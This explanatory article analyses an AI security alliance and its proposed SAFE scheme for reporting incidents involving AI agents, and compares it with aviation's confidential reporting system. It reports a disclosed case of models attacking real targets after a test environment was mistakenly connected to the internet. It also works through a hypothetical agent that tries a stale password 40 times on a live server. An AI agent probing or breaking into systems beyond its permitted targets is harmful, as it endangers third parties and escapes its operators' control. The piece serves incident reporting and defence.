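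The alliance continued the campaign. In its launch statement, NVIDIA asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites new members to help shape guidance for policymakers. The Linux Foundation used its launch post to defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Distillation has little to do with protecting a company's network, but it matters a great deal to companies that want to build competitive models cheaply. Amodei, whose company has the opposite interest, wants the government to stop industrial-scale distillation.

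A company's business usually predicts its position, so a policymaker learns little from the number of companies on each side, though this doesn't make either argument wrong.

### The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the alliance's first partners, and SiliconANGLE reported in August that they still had not joined. All three belong to CoSAI and back Akrites, where they work on security with many of the alliance's members.

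Their reasons are uncertain. The Stack reports that Amodei attributed Anthropic's absence to his concerns about open-weight models being turned into weapons, but in his published statement he discusses the open letter and never mentions the alliance. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have given a reason. Both signed the letter in favour of open weights, so opposition to open models would not fully explain their absence.

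The absence of these companies matters less for the alliance's tools, which are open source and which anyone can use without joining. It is a bigger problem for the plan to share incidents, because the best-known incidents involve their models. One is the break-in at Hugging Face. In another, which Anthropic disclosed on 31 July, three of its models attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack reached the systems of a real security company. Cybersecurity Dive said it was unclear how much influence the plan would have while OpenAI and Anthropic stayed outside the alliance.

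### A draft for reporting agents' accidents

The plan is called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote a first draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August. The foundation says that companies usually investigate AI security incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves.

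Membership would be open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and government and standards bodies. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), government agencies would take part only as "non-controlling observers".

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without permission or breaches confidential information, or if an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. The table combines the deadlines given by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

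| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers if there is a credible exposure of data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

The deadline of four business days is strict compared with the 15 days that the EU's AI Act allows for most serious incidents. Members can more easily avoid the 30-day report, because they can cite security, legal or investigative reasons for withholding it.

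Members would also preserve evidence, which Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists as prompts, logs, records of the agent's tool use, the versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, and any human approvals. Reviewers would then examine the whole system, including the staff who ran it and the suppliers it depended on. When the same failure recurred, SAFE would recommend a remedy and might publish a test or detection rule that others could use directly.

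The draft's most important sentence for AI safety is "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An agent's break-in would be reportable even if the agent thought it was in a simulation. Lin and colleagues would use intent to classify such an event as a safety or security matter. SAFE would collect it either way, and the reviewers could look for causes in both fields.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that SAFE is needed because such events, like many flaws in models, may leave nothing to patch (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

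SAFE would still leave out much of AI safety. It would probably not cover a hospital's model that gives a wrong drug dose, because the model has not broken into anything. The listed evidence also describes what an agent did and its surroundings, but not how its developer trained it. Reviewers could therefore find out that a barrier had failed more easily than why the agent had tried to cross it. TinyFish, a company that develops AI agents, argues that institutions that rely on such lists effectively miss any event that leaves none of the required evidence.

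### Forty failed logins

Suppose a security company is testing whether an agent can break into a copy of the furniture shop's website. The testers believe the copy is on a closed network, but overnight the cloud company that hosts the network changed a setting that connected it to the internet. On Tuesday morning the agent finds an old password in the test files and tries it 40 times on the shop's real server. The shop replaced that password last year, so every attempt fails. An engineer notices an unfamiliar address in the log and stops the agent at once.

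*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not, and this event fits that definition. If the engineer had become suspicious and let the test continue, the company would have had a full incident to report.

The company saves the agent's prompts and commands, the network settings and the time the engineer stepped in. It tells the shop the same day, so the shop can check its own records. The agent accessed no customer data, so the 72-hour notice does not apply. The company sends SAFE its confidential report by the following Monday.

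The reviewers find several weaknesses. The harness had no list of permitted targets. No alarm went off, and the engineer looked at the log by chance. The cloud company had removed the barrier that everything else depended on. SAFE's proposed review includes a question about this kind of change by a supplier.

If three other members reported something similar, SAFE could recommend that testers block all outside connections by default, list the permitted targets and have someone independent check the isolation. The draft includes these measures among its examples. SAFE could also publish a small program that tries to reach the internet from inside a test network and cancels the test if it connects. A hospital could run that program before testing its own agents, without knowing whose near miss had led to it.

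After 30 days the company would publish a short account, unless it had grounds not to, and after 90 days it would give an update on its repairs.

All this depends on the company deciding to report, and its lawyer would probably advise against it. Servers on the internet receive failed logins all the time, so the shop might never notice these 40. Once the company tells the shop, the shop knows whom to blame, and the evidence the company preserved could be used against it. If the company kept quiet, SAFE would have no way of finding out.

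Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because failed attempts, unlike breaches, don't make the news on their own. For the same reason, companies risk the least by hiding them.

### What makes pilots report

The proposal is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send written accounts of mistakes and close calls. TinyFish reports that the system has received more than a million reports without exposing a reporter's identity. It attributes this success to three conditions: an independent organisation holds the reports, reporters receive protection from penalties, and staff remove identities before a report enters the database.

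NASA's independence matters because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, can suspend a pilot's licence and NASA cannot. Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA promptly. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

| Condition | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
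| Who reports | Individuals, voluntarily | Organisations that have agreed to report |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which does not regulate or sell flights | A neutral body, still to be set up |
| Protection from penalties | Yes, within limits | None |
| Identity | Removed before the report enters the database | Confidential, but affected organisations must be told |
| Evidence | Mainly a written account | A detailed technical record |

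SAFE would be neutral between companies, since the draft calls for independent governance in which no vendor controls the findings, but it could not offer legal protection. TinyFish quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had preserved. Only lawmakers, regulators or courts could grant immunity, although members could agree by contract not to sue one another over events they had reported.

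Hiding who filed a report would also be harder than in aviation. Thousands of people could have filed a report about a pilot who misheard an altitude, but only a few companies could have filed one about an unreleased model that escaped from a test of hacking skill.

Axios reports that the alliance is counting on the security community's habit of sharing information to make up for the missing protection. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But security teams mostly share what attackers did to them. In a SAFE report, a company would describe what its own agent had done to someone else, which is far more awkward.

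Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything an agent does. This comparison further complicates the analogy with aviation because flight recorders are used mainly in accident investigation. After a crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the recorders and can compel people to give evidence, so it doesn't depend on their goodwill. ASRS works mostly from what people choose to write, which lets a pilot admit a small mistake to NASA without handing over a complete record of the flight.

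SAFE would ask companies for full records of incidents, but it would not give them the protection that pilots receive, and it would not have the powers of a crash investigator. Splitting the draft in two might work better. Members could send short accounts of near misses, without names or logs, to a trusted outsider, and provide full records only after an agent had entered someone's system. The outsider would get less detail about each near miss, but members would probably report more of them.

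MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, has run a simpler exchange for AI incidents since 2024. Organisations can submit incidents voluntarily, and MITRE shares anonymised information with a community of contributors. MITRE does not sell AI products, so it resembles NASA more closely than a vendors' alliance does, but like the alliance it cannot waive penalties. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that few people know about coordinators such as MITRE and that existing channels don't share reports with one another. If SAFE opens without a link to MITRE's exchange, companies may split their reports of near misses between the two, and neither may receive enough to reveal a pattern.

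### A new home without a published charter

Critics soon asked who would run the alliance. Alan Shimel, the founder of the technology publisher Techstrong, argued that it needed "one neutral home". On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed it to the Linux Foundation. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the decision and asked why NVIDIA had not done this from the start. Vaughan-Nichols had found it troubling that one company largely directed the alliance.

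The move reduces NVIDIA's control, but it does not settle who makes decisions. TinyFish had compared SAFE with aviation and listed the lack of a governance structure among SAFE's weaknesses. When the alliance moved, its home page described it as a Linux Foundation project and invited organisations to join, but named no board and linked to no charter. SAFE was still a request for comments. The Linux Foundation (2026) publicised the move again on 14 September, in a press release about building a shared defence for AI.

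As of early December, the alliance does not appear to have announced a charter, a final version of SAFE or a first report. Linux Foundation projects normally adopt a charter, so one may exist or be in preparation. CoSAI had published rules on voting, conflicts and patents by the time it produced guidance. SAFE needs more than such rules because it would hold secrets as well as documents.

A collection of members' logs, network settings and credentials would be very useful to an attacker, and some of it to a competitor. The Linux Foundation quotes the draft's principle that "trust is not a security control". Before sharing its records, a company could reasonably apply that principle to SAFE itself and ask who can read them, when they will be deleted, and what happens if a court demands them.
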